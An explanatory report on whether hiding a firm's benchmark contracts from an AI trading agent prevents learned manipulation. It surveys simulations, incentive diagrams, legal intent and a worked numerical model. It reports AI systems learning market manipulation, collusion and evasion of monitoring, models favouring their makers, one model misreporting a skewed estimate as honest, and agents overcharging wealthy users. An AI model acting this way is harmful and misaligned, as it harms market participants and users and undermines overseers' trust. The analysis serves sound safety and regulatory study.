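# Hiding a Principal's Outside Stakes from an AI Agent to Prevent Learned Manipulation

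## What it means to hide a stake from an agent

Hiding a stake from an agent means keeping an AI system from learning what else the person or firm it acts for would gain from its actions. Otherwise, a system that learns by trial and error may start to distort a price or a piece of advice because the distortion benefits its owner elsewhere.

A firm might run a program to buy and sell a security while also holding 40 contracts that pay out on the security's average price over the day, so that a one-dollar rise in the average brings it $40. The program can earn money for the firm by trading well. It can also buy too much at prices that are too high, which raises the average enough that the contracts gain more than the trades lose. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) describes a simulated market in which a program learned through training to trade at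 a loss in this way.

The firm in this example is the *principal*, the person or firm on whose behalf someone else acts. The program is the *agent*, the person or AI system that acts for the principal. The 40 contracts are an *outside stake*, something the principal gains or loses, beyond the agent's own task, from outcomes the agent can affect. The average price is a *benchmark*, a published figure that determines what other contracts pay. Benchmarks are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation because the volume of contracts that depend on one is often far larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it, so a small loss on the trades can produce a large gain on the contracts.

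The program learns by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a number called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. The *observation* is all the input the program receives when it chooses an action, such as recent prices and the number of units of the security it holds. Because the observation and reward are separate, a programmer can include the 40 contracts in the reward but leave them out of the observation. The program then trains on a gain from contracts it cannot observe. If training leads it to distort the average price without anyone having specified that behavior, this is *learned manipulation*.

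Banks use rules, separate staff and access limits to keep one part of a firm from learning what another part knows. This is called an *information barrier*, or Chinese wall. The equivalent for the trading program is to leave the firm's position in the contracts out of the program's observation.

### Four routes from the stake to the trades

The contracts can affect the program's trades if the program observes them, if its reward depends on them, if they influence which programs the firm keeps, or if the program is disposed to help the firm and makes a good guess about them. Hiding the contracts from the program blocks only the first of these routes directly.

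If the program's observations include the firm's position in the contracts, it can buy when the firm gains from a higher average, sell when the firm gains from a lower one, and leave the price alone when the position is zero. A language model's observations also include its instructions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers an agent whose platform has told it to favour certain sellers even when they are more expensive.

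Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) formalised this route in *Agent Incentives*. They drew decisions as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and marked the agent's decision and the quantity it maximises. An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if every best strategy changes its decision when that variable changes. They proved that this incentive can exist only if a chain of arrows runs from the variable to the decision through an input that is useful to the agent. Deleting the arrow from the contracts to the program's input therefore removes the response incentive, provided no other chain connects the contracts to that input.

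**Reward.** Now suppose the firm shows the program only market data but trains it on total profit, which is trading gains plus the payout on the contracts. The firm might do this simply because it cares about total profit. In the diagram, an arrow still runs from the program's orders to the average price, and another from the average price to the reward. Everitt and colleagues call the result an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that moving the average is a means to a higher reward. Such an incentive is possible when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the quantity the agent maximises. This condition doesn't depend on what the agent observes. The diagrams don't show how strong the incentive is, which depends on the numbers involved.

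Selection can favor manipulation even when a firm keeps the contracts out of both the observation and the reward. The firm might train twenty versions of the program on trading profit alone, run each for a month, and keep the three under which the firm as a whole made the most money. That total includes the contracts' payoff, so a version that happens to buy heavily while the day's average is forming will score very well. The three survivors may therefore move the benchmark, even though none of the twenty was ever rewarded for doing so.

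Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this effect in a small experiment in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Their learner had to predict two random numbers, and the best forecast for both was zero. A forecast above 0.5 for one of them was an error, but it made the other number easier to predict in the next round. Under ordinary training, learners almost never made this error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, learners often made the error, although the measure of performance had not changed.

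Selection is hard to prevent because the person selecting still has the stake. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) makes this point about developers who profit when users stay engaged. Correcting a model's behaviour can improve its answers, but the developer still has a financial interest in engagement when making every later decision. A firm with 40 contracts is in the same position whenever it decides which program to run next.

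Language models bring dispositions from earlier training to new tasks. Suppose the trading agent is a language model disposed by its training to help whoever deploys it, and nobody tells it about the contracts. The model reads an email about a payment to the firm's derivatives broker, infers that the firm gains from a higher average, and buys. The email is a *proxy*, something the agent can see that is statistically related to what is hidden from it.

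Loyalty is normally a virtue in an agent, but it inclines an agent that has guessed about its principal's contracts to move the benchmark. *AI Agents and the Law* explains that loyalty in agency law includes giving the principal all the benefits of the agent's actions. Researchers now test and train language models for something similar. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes agents that should hold their principal's positions under pressure from the other party, and *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports on training a small model to guard its principal's private information and resist manipulation. Both papers are concerned with protecting the principal against the other party.

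There is some evidence that models favour a company's interests without being asked to. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable each answer was. On their scale, 1 would mean a model is always favourable about its own maker and always unfavourable about the others, and 0 means no difference. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did not favour their makers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found that when a user asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop and mentioned a possible investment, Claude models gave lower odds if the investment was in Anthropic, which makes them, than if it was in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias.

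Neither result separates loyalty from other possible causes. Finke and Casper offer three explanations but cannot tell which is right. The companies may have trained for the behavior on purpose, other training choices may have produced it by accident, or the models may have formed the goal themselves because they know who made them. Deliberate training would belong under reward. The maker's identity was also hardly hidden, since almost all deployed models receive it in their instructions.

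### Hiding, removing and instructing

Instead of hiding its 40 contracts, a firm that is worried about them can take them out of the reward, or it can leave everything as it is and tell the agent to disregard them.

Removing the contracts from the reward means computing it from trading profit alone, so money lost in pushing up the average counts only as a loss. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes a parallel case, a system that picks social media posts to maximise clicks. Such a system may gain by changing users' opinions, because more emotional users can be easier to predict. The designers cannot stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from each user's original opinions. Changing those opinions then does not increase its reward.

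This can also fail through a proxy. Carey and colleagues warn that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable stands in for it. Suppose the firm values the program's own holdings at the closing price, which moves with the day's average. A program that holds the security then has a reason to push the price up, and the contracts gain value as a result.

Hiding and removing are easy to confuse, partly because of the word "hidden". Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* when a behaviour would raise performance, and *hidden* from a learner that would not learn to act on it more often than chance, however long it trained. They add that people often hide incentives they might have removed. They use "hidden" to describe the outcome of learning, whereas keeping the contracts out of the program's input is a step someone takes beforehand, which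 may or may not have that outcome.

Instructing the agent takes the least effort of these measures, but it is unreliable with language models. In one test, Betley and colleagues asked models how many black spots there are on all living giraffes. The user wanted the most accurate estimate possible, but mentioned a bet that would send a donation to a good or a bad cause, depending on which side of a threshold the answer fell. Most models shifted their estimates to some degree towards the good donation. In one run, an answer below 40 million would send the donation to the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million, then moved to 48 million, 41 million and finally 36 million. Along the way, its reasoning summary described the estimate as honest regardless of the framing. In another test, coding agents graded answers labelled with the names of different models and favoured some names over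 others. An instruction to grade fairly removed this bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026), in *Et Tu, Brute?*, tested hiding and instructing in the same experiment. Their agents booked flights and chose insurance for invented users, and most of the models recommended more expensive options to users who appeared wealthy. Asking for the cheapest flight did not reliably stop this. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, though the gap was only about $20 for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A hard price limit worked much better than the word "cheapest" for most capable models. Blocking the agents' access to financial data also worked, shrinking gaps of up to $198 on flights to $20 or less. Blocking data merely correlated with wealth did not work. With employment data blocked, Claude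 Opus 4.8's gap on insurance rose from $284 to $317 a month. When agents had no profile but could read the user's inbox, they worked out the user's wealth from the emails.

This result supports hiding, as long as one hides the right thing, but it applies to the trading firm only by analogy. The hidden fact was the user's wealth, which is not an outside stake. The models had also finished training before the experiment began, and nothing in the experiment rewarded them for charging the wealthy more. Once the financial data and its proxies were hidden, the models had no other source for the information, whereas a program still being trained on total profit can get it through training.

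### The case for hiding and the main doubt

The argument for hiding a stake is strongest when the stake varies. An agent cannot tailor its actions to a stake it knows nothing about. Suppose the firm's position changes every day, so that it gains from a higher average on some days and a lower one on others, and nothing the program can see is related to which kind of day it is. Pushing the average up would help the contracts on some days and hurt them on others, but it would cost money in the market every day. If the gains and losses on the contracts balance out, the best the program can do is trade well, even if the contracts are included in its reward.

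Hiding the contracts also has practical advantages. The firm can keep them, and it can hide them from a finished model whose training it does not control. It also does not need a list of forbidden tactics, because, as Krueger and colleagues observe, managing a learner's incentives can discourage whole classes of strategy even when no one knows what form those strategies would take.

The main doubt about hiding a stake is that learning follows reward, whether or not the source of the reward is visible. If the position stays fixed at 40 contracts throughout training on total profit, the program sees prices and its own holdings, then receives a reward at the end of each day. The reward tended to be higher on days when the program happened to buy heavily, so training makes heavy buying more likely. The program never needs information about the contracts. Wellman (2023), in *Written Testimony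 before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, said that his group's research had shown an AI could learn to manipulate a benchmark "given only the objective of seeking profit". He added that much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and that how it would apply to such a program is unclear.

The more recent *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) shows how little a learner may need to know. Its program traded one asset over 21 steps and had to begin and end with none of it. In the simulated market, a run of small purchases raises the price by more than one large sale of the same total lowers it, so a trader can profit from its own effect on the price. The program was not given this rule. When prices were moderately volatile, it still found profitable manipulation, and did better than another method that started with the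 correct form of the rule and only had to estimate the numbers in it. This supports the doubt only indirectly, because the program lacked knowledge of how prices form and the market had no outside stake to hide. Neither method found the manipulation at high volatility, which suggests that a noisy reward can also keep an agent from learning a profitable strategy.

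## The simulated trader that learned to move a benchmark

Researchers at the University of Michigan simulated a market that includes a trader like the firm with 40 contracts. In the first version, described in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman wrote the manipulating trader's rule by hand. Shearer and Rauterberg later added strategies produced by reinforcement learning. The formulas in the hand-written version show exactly where the contracts affect the trader's orders and where they affect its payoff.

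### How the market works

In the simulation, ten ordinary traders, called background traders, and one manipulator trade a single security. A run lasts 10,000 time steps, and each trader arrives at random times, about 50 times per run on average. On arrival, it cancels any unfilled order it has and submits a new one to buy or sell a single unit at a stated price or better. Unfilled orders wait in an order book until a matching order arrives. No trader can own more than ten units or owe more than ten.

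The security has an underlying value that starts at 100,000. Random shocks move it, but at each step it also drifts 5 percent of the way back towards 100,000. Traders observe this value with some error. They also have private reasons to buy or sell the security, which the simulation represents as a random personal value for each extra unit, with each unit worth less than the last. Traders trade mainly because their personal values differ.

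A background trader estimates what the security will be worth at the end of the run, adds its personal value for the next unit, and tries to beat that price by a random amount between 0 and 1,000. A trader who values a unit at 100,000 might offer 99,600 for it. If an order already in the book would give the trader a large enough fraction of the profit it was aiming for, it takes that order instead. The background traders' five strategies differ only in this fraction, which ranges from 10 to 100 percent. Economists call these *zero-intelligence* traders because they follow a simple rule and do not reason about what the others are doing.

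The benchmark is the volume-weighted average price, which is the total money paid in all trades divided by the number of units traded. Since every trade here is for one unit, it equals the average trade price. Shearer and colleagues chose it because a theoretical analysis by Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak had found it fairly robust and unbiased, so it was not an easy benchmark to manipulate.

The manipulator trades in the same market but also has contracts that pay out on the benchmark. Its payoff is

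total surplus = market surplus + ψ × benchmark

where market surplus is what the manipulator gains from trading the security, and ψ (the Greek letter psi) is its holding of contracts, either +40 or −40. With +40 it gains when the average rises, and with −40 when the average falls. The contracts cover four times as many units as the manipulator could ever own of the security itself.

Its rule for choosing a price adds one term to the background traders' rule:

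order price = ordinary order price + sign(ψ) × ε

The sign is +1 for a holding of +40 and −1 for −40. The offset ε (epsilon) could be 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000.

For example, a manipulator might hold +40 contracts, have an offset of 2,500, and value the next unit at 100,000. An ordinary trader with the same valuation would offer between 99,000 and 100,000 for the unit. The manipulator offers between 101,500 and 102,500, and will accept an existing sell order above 100,000 if the price is within its limit. To sell, an ordinary trader would ask for 100,000 to 101,000, while the manipulator asks for 102,500 to 103,500. It therefore buys at prices above its own valuation and refuses to sell at prices it would otherwise accept. Overpaying by 1,500 on each of ten units would cost 15,000, which the contracts would recover if the average rose by 375, less than 0.4 percent.

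Shearer and colleagues then looked for an *equilibrium*, a combination of strategies from which no trader could gain by switching to another strategy on the list. They ran at least 50,000 simulations of each combination they examined. They searched in three kinds of market, ranging from one with a steady value that traders observed poorly to one with a volatile value that they observed well, and with contracts of both signs. In all six settings they found an equilibrium in which the manipulator used the offset of 2,500. It could also have used an offset of 5,000, but presumably the extra trading losses were too large for the contracts to cover.

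### Who gained and who lost

The manipulator lost money on its trades but gained more on its contracts. The background traders also gained, because the manipulator bought from them at inflated prices or sold to them at depressed ones. The losers were the people on the opposite side of the benchmark contracts, who are not part of the simulation. The figures below are invented, but their signs match the changes in the simulation, with the outside parties added.

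| | Change in trading gains | Change in contract payout | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulator | −10 | +25 | +15 |
| Ten background traders | +7 | 0 | +7 |
| Parties on the other side of the contracts | 0 | −25 | −25 |
| Everyone | −3 | 0 | −3 |

The background traders gain less than the manipulator loses because manipulation moves units to traders who value them less. A manipulator that wants a higher average buys units from traders who value them more than it does and who sell only because it overpays. Shearer and colleagues also give a simplified example in which one side's trading loss exactly equals the other side's gain, but the example leaves out this waste, which did occur in their simulation.

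In these results, the traders who deal with the manipulator every day profit from it, so they have no reason to avoid or report it. The people who lose may never trade the security. Shearer and colleagues add that whoever publishes a benchmark often earns little from it, and so has a weak incentive to make it hard to manipulate. They give the example of LIBOR, the interest rate at the centre of a banking scandal.

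Shearer and Rauterberg reported the same pattern of gains and losses after adding strategies from deep reinforcement learning, in which training adjusts a neural network that chooses the actions. With this addition, the model covers learned manipulation. In 2019 a person had to decide that the manipulator should add an offset in the direction of its contracts, but a learning program doesn't need to be given that rule.

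The setting makes manipulation easier in some ways. The manipulator is one of only eleven traders, so it places a noticeable share of all orders, and the others never adapt during a run to exploit a trader who overpays. Moving an average that thousands of traders contribute to would cost more, though a real firm could also have far more than 40 contracts. However, Shearer and colleagues point out that their hand-written manipulator ignores the state of the market, so a more sophisticated one might do better.

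### Taking the contracts out of the reward, or out of sight

The contracts enter the 2019 model in two places. Through the term sign(ψ) in the pricing rule, the manipulator uses information about the contracts when it places an order. Through the term ψ × benchmark in the payoff, it profits when the contracts gain value. Nothing was hidden from the manipulator, and its payoff included the whole stake. A firm that wanted to prevent the manipulation could delete either term, but the consequences would be quite different depending on which one it deleted.

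Without the contracts, the program's payoff is only market surplus, which manipulation lowered in the simulation. This is good evidence for removing the stake from the reward, at least when the program gains nothing in its own trading by moving the benchmark.

The firm could instead delete the contracts from the pricing rule but leave them in the payoff. A trader that doesn't know the sign of its contracts can't tell which way to push the benchmark, so at first this seems to work too. The strategy with an offset of 0 already behaves this way, placing the same orders whatever its contracts are while still receiving their payout. It never manipulates, but it earned a lower total surplus than the strategy with an offset of 2,500, so the equilibrium search did not select it.

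That search compared strategies by total surplus, including the contracts. If the list had contained only plain offsets of −2,500, 0 and +2,500, with no reference to the contracts, "always add 2,500" would have won for a manipulator with +40 contracts, because it produces exactly the same orders as the strategy that did win and so earns the same total surplus. The trader following it would have no information about the contracts but would still move the benchmark by just as much, because whoever ran the comparison would have ranked the strategies on a figure that included the stake.

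Reinforcement learning makes this kind of comparison thousands of times, so hiding a fixed position from the agent achieves little. Hiding a position that changes sign at random could work, however. The 2019 experiments test neither case, because they fixed the sign in each setting and gave the manipulator a rule that used it.

Wellman describes an AI that learned to manipulate with only the objective of seeking profit, but it matters whose profit and from what. In the 2019 model, the manipulator represents an investor who maximises combined profit from the market and the benchmark. An engineer who tells a program to maximise "the firm's profit" may not be thinking about benchmark contracts, but if the accounting system includes them, the reward will include them too.

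A firm can also have good reasons to let its program see its contracts. Suppose the firm has promised to sell a client some of the security at the day's average price. To avoid a loss if the price rises, it needs to buy gradually over the day, and the program can do this only if it has access to the contract. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* warns that such hedging, along with index rebalancing and the duty to get clients a good price, often produces the same trading patterns as manipulation.

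It may therefore be better to show a hedging program the contracts but leave their payout out of its reward. The firm could tell it to buy a certain number of units by the end of the day and reward it for doing so cheaply. Pushing up the average would then only raise its costs. The firm would still have to set the number honestly, because a target larger than the hedge requires would reintroduce the manipulation through the instructions.

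### Manipulation that needs no outside stake

In all these cases, the manipulator loses in one place to gain in another. Other kinds of manipulation are profitable within the market where the program trades. Hiding an outside stake can't prevent those, because they don't depend on one.

The best-known example is *spoofing*. A trader who wants to sell places large buy orders without intending to have them filled. Other traders take these as a sign of demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them at the higher price and cancels the buy orders. All of the profit shows up in the spoofer's ordinary trading account.

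Spoofing works by misleading people, but the Michigan manipulator didn't need to mislead anyone. The background traders in that market judge the security's value from their own observations, not from other people's orders. They also expect the value to return to 100,000, so strongly that an observation from 100 steps before the end has a weight of less than 1 percent in their estimate. The manipulator paid to move the average, trade by trade. A program could move it as far for less money against traders who do read the order book.

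*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) treats spoofing and *pinging* as problems that a reinforcement learner might solve. In pinging, a trader sends small orders to discover whether larger ones are hidden. The paper models traders who observe everything relevant about the market and traders who observe only part of it. Incomplete information about the market is thus a normal condition for manipulation and does not ensure that a trader will be honest.

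A program can also push up a price by buying and then sell as it rises. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a program that learned to profit from its own effect on the price. They used *deep deterministic policy gradient*, a method with two neural networks. One chooses how much to buy or sell, and the other estimates how much reward will eventually follow from that choice. Training improves the second network's estimates and adjusts the first towards choices with high estimated rewards. The method suits trading because the program can choose any quantity, whereas simpler methods limit it to a short list of quantities.

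When volatility was low, the competing method that started from the correct rule was better at finding the manipulation than the learning program, probably because a calm market lets it estimate the rule's numbers accurately. The learning program did better when those estimates were less reliable, a situation closer to that of a firm entering an unfamiliar market.

A trading program can also move prices with words. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) describes a simulated trading program that can use a language model to post messages for other traders to read. The program learned to increase its profit by changing the sentiment of its posts. Wellman had told the Senate committee in 2023 to expect AI to amplify "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which people talk up an asset they own and then sell it. Here too, the relevant stake is the program's own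 holding of the security.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that trading programs can also collude, keeping their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

A firm cannot prevent these tactics by hiding the program's own position from it, because a program can hardly trade without knowing what it owns. The firm also cannot remove the gain from the reward, because the gain is trading profit, which the firm wants the program to earn. It has to act against the tactics themselves, for example by penalising orders that look like spoofing during training, or by monitoring the program afterwards. Both approaches require a description of the forbidden behaviour, which the firm would not need if it could hide or remove the stake.

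A learning program that is monitored can also learn to avoid detection. Wellman testified that in his group's studies, a manipulator that evaded detection also manipulated less effectively. That would limit the damage, but he was not sure it would always be the case.

### Intent, and whether ignorance is a defence

Hiding the contracts might protect the firm from legal liability even when it fails to protect the benchmark, because much of the law on market manipulation depends on intent. The US Commodity Exchange Act, which governs futures and similar contracts, defines spoofing as making a bid or offer with the intent to cancel it before execution. In a traditional price-manipulation case under the same law, the government must show that the defendant could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the defendant caused the artificial price and specifically intended to.

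Intent matters because a trade that moves a benchmark is not manipulative in itself. A firm that buys all day to hedge a promise to a client may submit the same orders as one that buys all day to raise the payout on its contracts. With human traders, investigators can tell the two apart by looking for a motive and for evidence that the trader acted on it, often in messages to colleagues.

Learned manipulation leaves much less evidence. The program may have no representation of anything like a plan to create a false price. It has adjusted itself towards orders that came before high rewards. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes this for Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the program keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation and updates it with experience. Programs trained this way develop strategies that the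 people they represent would not have envisioned. The motive then belongs to people who did not plan the manipulation, while something like a plan exists in the program, which has no information about the motive if the contracts are hidden from it. Wellman calls this sort of gap an "AI loophole" because the law assumes that people make the decisions and may fail to hold anyone accountable when they don't.

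Hiding the firm's contracts from the program would widen the gap in one respect. If the program's inputs included the contracts, and its buying followed their sign from day to day, an investigator could show that the trades depended on the stake. If the contracts were hidden, the records would show that the program received prices and its own holdings and traded on those. A firm could present these records as proof of good faith, but they would look the same whether or not the reward included the contracts.

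Hiding the contracts from the program should not be a good defence, because the intent that matters legally is that of the people at the firm, and those who wrote the program's reward still know about the contracts. Criminal law has long held that someone who deliberately uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty of it. A manager who bases a program's reward on the contracts because he hopes it will learn to push the average is in much the same position, however little the program knows.

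The harder case is a manager who never considered manipulation. He put total profit into the reward because that is what the firm wants, and the manipulation surprised him. He probably wouldn't be liable under a standard of specific intent, but he might be under a standard of recklessness. A rule that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission adopted in 2011 covers reckless use of manipulative devices, though mainly where there is some deception. The argument for recklessness gets stronger as the risk becomes better known, so after the Michigan experiments, a firm that trains a program on the payout of benchmark contracts has less excuse for being surprised. A firm that sees its program moving the average and keeps running it can no longer say that it didn't know.

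Some laws avoid much of this difficulty because they are based on effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers trading that gives, or is likely to give, misleading signals about a price, as well as behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. Regulators can impose administrative penalties under it without proving that anyone intended the result, so the program's ignorance is almost irrelevant.

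Where intent does matter, the most useful evidence about a learning program would be its reward formula and the record of how the firm chose which version to run. If both leave out the contracts, the firm can reasonably claim that it was not trying to profit from the benchmark. A list of the program's inputs cannot establish this, because a program can learn to increase the payoff from a stake that is not among its inputs.

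## A worked model of a trader that cannot see the stake

A program can profit from contracts it never observes, but how much depends on how predictable they are. A small model can quantify this relationship. The model was made for this report, and its numbers are invented except for the stake of 40, which matches the contracts in the Michigan simulation.

Each day the program places one order for a security. The order has size *a*, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale. Trading costs a²/2, so an order twice as large costs four times as much. The order also moves the benchmark by 0.1a. The firm's outside stake, *s*, is either +40 or −40 contracts, which pay s times the change in the benchmark. The reward adds the trading result to the outside gain:

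reward = −a²/2 + 0.1 × a × s

The program has no other reason to trade, so without a stake its best order is zero, and any other order is manipulation.

Suppose the program sees that the stake is +40, so the outside gain is 4a. An order of 1 costs 0.5 and brings in 4. Each further unit brings in another 4 but costs more than the one before, and beyond an order of 4 the extra cost exceeds the extra gain. The program therefore buys 4, which loses 8 on the trade and gains 16 outside, for a net of 8. With a stake of −40, it sells 4 and nets the same.

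### The best order when the stake is hidden

If the firm hides the stake but leaves it in the reward, the program has to choose the same order on all days that look the same to it. Its average reward on those days depends on the average stake, so

best order = 0.1 × the stake it should expect, given what it sees

If the firm is long (+40) and short (−40) equally often, and nothing the program sees is correlated with the firm's position, the expected stake is zero, so the best order is also zero. Buying 4 every day would net 8 on long days and lose 24 on short days.

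If the firm is instead long 75 percent of the time, the expected stake is 0.75 × 40 − 0.25 × 40 = 20, and the program buys 2 every day. It nets 6 on a long day. On a short day its buying pushes the benchmark the wrong way and it loses 10, but it still gains 2 a day on average.

A proxy can do more damage than a lean like this. Suppose the firm is long half the time, but the program sees a proxy that gives the correct sign of the stake on 90 percent of days. The expected stake is then 32 in the direction the proxy indicates, and the program places an order of 3.2. This earns a net 5.12, 64 percent of what the program would earn if it saw the contracts.

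| Stake | Order | Trading loss | Average outside gain | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 4, in the stake's direction | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Hidden, long half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden, long 75% of the time | Buy 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Hidden, with a 90% accurate proxy | 3.2, in the proxy's direction | 5.12 | 10.24 | 5.12 |
| Hidden, always long | Buy 4 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Visible, but not in the reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

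In the last row, the reward is −a²/2, so any nonzero order loses money no matter how much the program knows about the contracts.

The program can find these orders without algebra because each step of training depends only on which orders earned more. When the firm is long 75 percent of the time, the average reward for an order of a is 2a − a²/2, which rises as a increases from zero to 2. Suppose each round of training changes the order by a tenth of the slope of that curve. Starting from zero, the order goes to 0.2, then 0.38, then 0.54, and reaches 1.76 after twenty rounds.

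### How much hiding removes

The best order gives an average net gain of 0.005 times the square of the expected stake. The expected stake may differ from day to day, because the program sees different things. The average of a squared quantity equals its squared average plus its variance, so over many days

average net gain = 0.005 × (squared average stake + explained variance)

The explained variance is the part of the stake's variance that the program can predict from its observations. When the stake is visible and balanced, its average is zero and the program can predict all 1,600 of its variance, which gives 0.005 × 1,600 = 8. When the stake is hidden and long 75 percent of the time, the square of its average is 400 and the explained variance is zero, which gives 0.005 × 400 = 2. The 90 percent proxy explains 1,024 of the 1,600, which gives 0.005 × 1,024 = 5.12.

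Hiding the stake removes only the effect of variation that the trader could otherwise see. If the stake is always +40, its squared average is 1,600 and there is no variation to hide. If it is long 75 percent of the time, hiding cuts the gain from 8 to 2. A firm that wants to know whether hiding will help should therefore compare its average position over the training period with the swings around that average.

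A proxy's value depends heavily on its accuracy. For a balanced stake, a proxy that is right a fraction p of the time is worth 8 × (2p − 1)², which is 0.32 at 60 percent and 1.28 at 70 percent. Weak proxies add up, though. Three independent ones, each right 70 percent of the time, are together worth about 2.97. A firm that deletes the most obvious proxy but leaves a dozen weak ones may not have achieved much.

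The factor 0.005 is half the square of 0.1, which is how far an order of 1 moves the benchmark. If orders moved the benchmark twice as far, every gain in the table would be four times as large.

### What one test order gives away

A program that sees its total reward can find out the sign of the stake if the firm keeps the same contracts for a while. It buys 1 and gets a reward of −0.5 + 4 = 3.5 if the firm is long, or −0.5 − 4 = −4.5 if the firm is short. From then on it can buy or sell 4 as if the contracts were visible. The test costs 0.5 on average. Because the model has no noise, an order of 0.1 would work as well and cost almost nothing.

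Real trading results are noisy. Suppose random fluctuations with a standard deviation of 80 affect the reward on each order. The program would then need about 1,600 orders of size 1 to identify the sign with 98 percent confidence. Orders of size 4 would cut this to 100. Either way, the program would lose 800 on these trades and need another 100 orders to earn it back. Hiding a position that the firm holds for a few weeks could therefore work in a noisy market, even if the program sees its reward. This fits the finding that Tsaknaki and colleagues' program failed at high volatility.

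Showing the program only its trading result would prevent the test, but training on the full reward would still lead to an order of 4 if the contracts never changed. Several experiments have also examined how a learner can exploit something absent from its input.

### Choosing programs by the firm's total profit

Suppose the firm trains only on the trading result, so the ideal order is zero. Training is imperfect, and five versions of the program end up ordering −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 a day. The firm tries them all out while it is long 40 contracts, and compares what it earned in total:

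| Daily order | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading result | −2 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Firm's total profit | −10 | −4.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 6 |

It keeps the version that buys 2, although no version traded worse. If it then repeatedly makes copies that buy one unit more or less, and chooses among them by the same figure, it will pick 3, then 4, and stop there. A program that sees the stake and is rewarded for it also buys 4.

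Short trials limit how much it helps to change the stake's sign at random. In about half of 20-day trials, the split between long and short days is at least as uneven as 12 to 8. With 12 long days and 8 short ones, the average stake is +8, and the version that buys 1 beats the version that does nothing by 0.3 a day. The firm then deploys a program that pushes up the benchmark every day for no lasting gain. Training on a short record of total profit can lead to the same mistake.

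### What the model leaves out

The quadratic cost keeps the algebra short. Another cost curve would change the order sizes, but the program would still act on the expected stake, because the outside gain is proportional to the stake. A fixed cost matters more because it can determine whether a program trades at all. With an expected penalty of 3 per order, say from the risk of getting caught, the program with the 75 percent lean would stop trading, while the one with the good proxy would continue.

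A real program also has ordinary reasons to trade, and manipulation would add to those trades. A program that should buy 10 would buy 14, which is much harder to notice than buying 4 when it should buy none. The program in the model maximizes only its average reward, whereas a cautious one would trade less when it was unsure of the stake. The model also leaves out a language model's disposition to help its owner.

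### The same structure as a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use arrow diagrams called *causal influence diagrams*. An arrow from a variable into a decision is an *information link*, which means the agent sees that variable before deciding. In the trader's diagram, two chains of arrows run from the order to the reward, one through the trading cost and the other through the benchmark. An arrow also runs from the contracts to the reward, and if the stake is visible, an information link runs from the contracts to the order.

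A variable has *value of information* if the agent could earn more by seeing it. In the trading model, seeing a balanced stake raises the average gain from 0 to 8, so its value of information is 8. The value is 6 if the firm is long 75 percent of the time, 2.88 if the program already has the 90 percent proxy, and zero if the firm is always long. In each case, this is the profit that hiding the stake removes. Unfortunately, this means that the better hiding works, the more the program would gain by discovering the stake.

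Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) note in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* that an agent may partly infer a hidden variable from what it does see. If the diagram is only an approximation, the agent may instead find a way to look at the variable, as a poker player might peek at an opponent's cards. Their main example is a system that recommends calorie intake. It cannot measure a user's physical activity, so it relies on a step count. An estimate of walking distance calculated from that count is useless to the system because it adds no information. Similarly, if the trader can read an email about the firm's contracts, deleting a summary of that email makes no difference. If only the email is deleted, the trader can still use the summary as a proxy.

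Value of information can also overstate the danger. Carey and colleagues note that by this measure a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. A trading program whose input is a fixed list of prices may likewise have no way to observe the stake, but an agent that can search the firm's files could look for it there.

### The path that hiding leaves in place

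Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by imagining the decision split into two copies. For the trader, one copy of the order sets the trading cost and the other moves the benchmark. The trader has an instrumental control incentive on the benchmark if changing only the second copy changes the expected reward. With a known stake of +40, both copies are 4 and the reward is 8. Setting the second copy to zero removes the outside gain but leaves the cost of 8, so the reward drops to −8.

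The incentive is possible as long as a path of arrows runs from the order through the benchmark to the reward. Deleting the information link from the contracts to the order leaves that path intact, so the diagram still allows the incentive.

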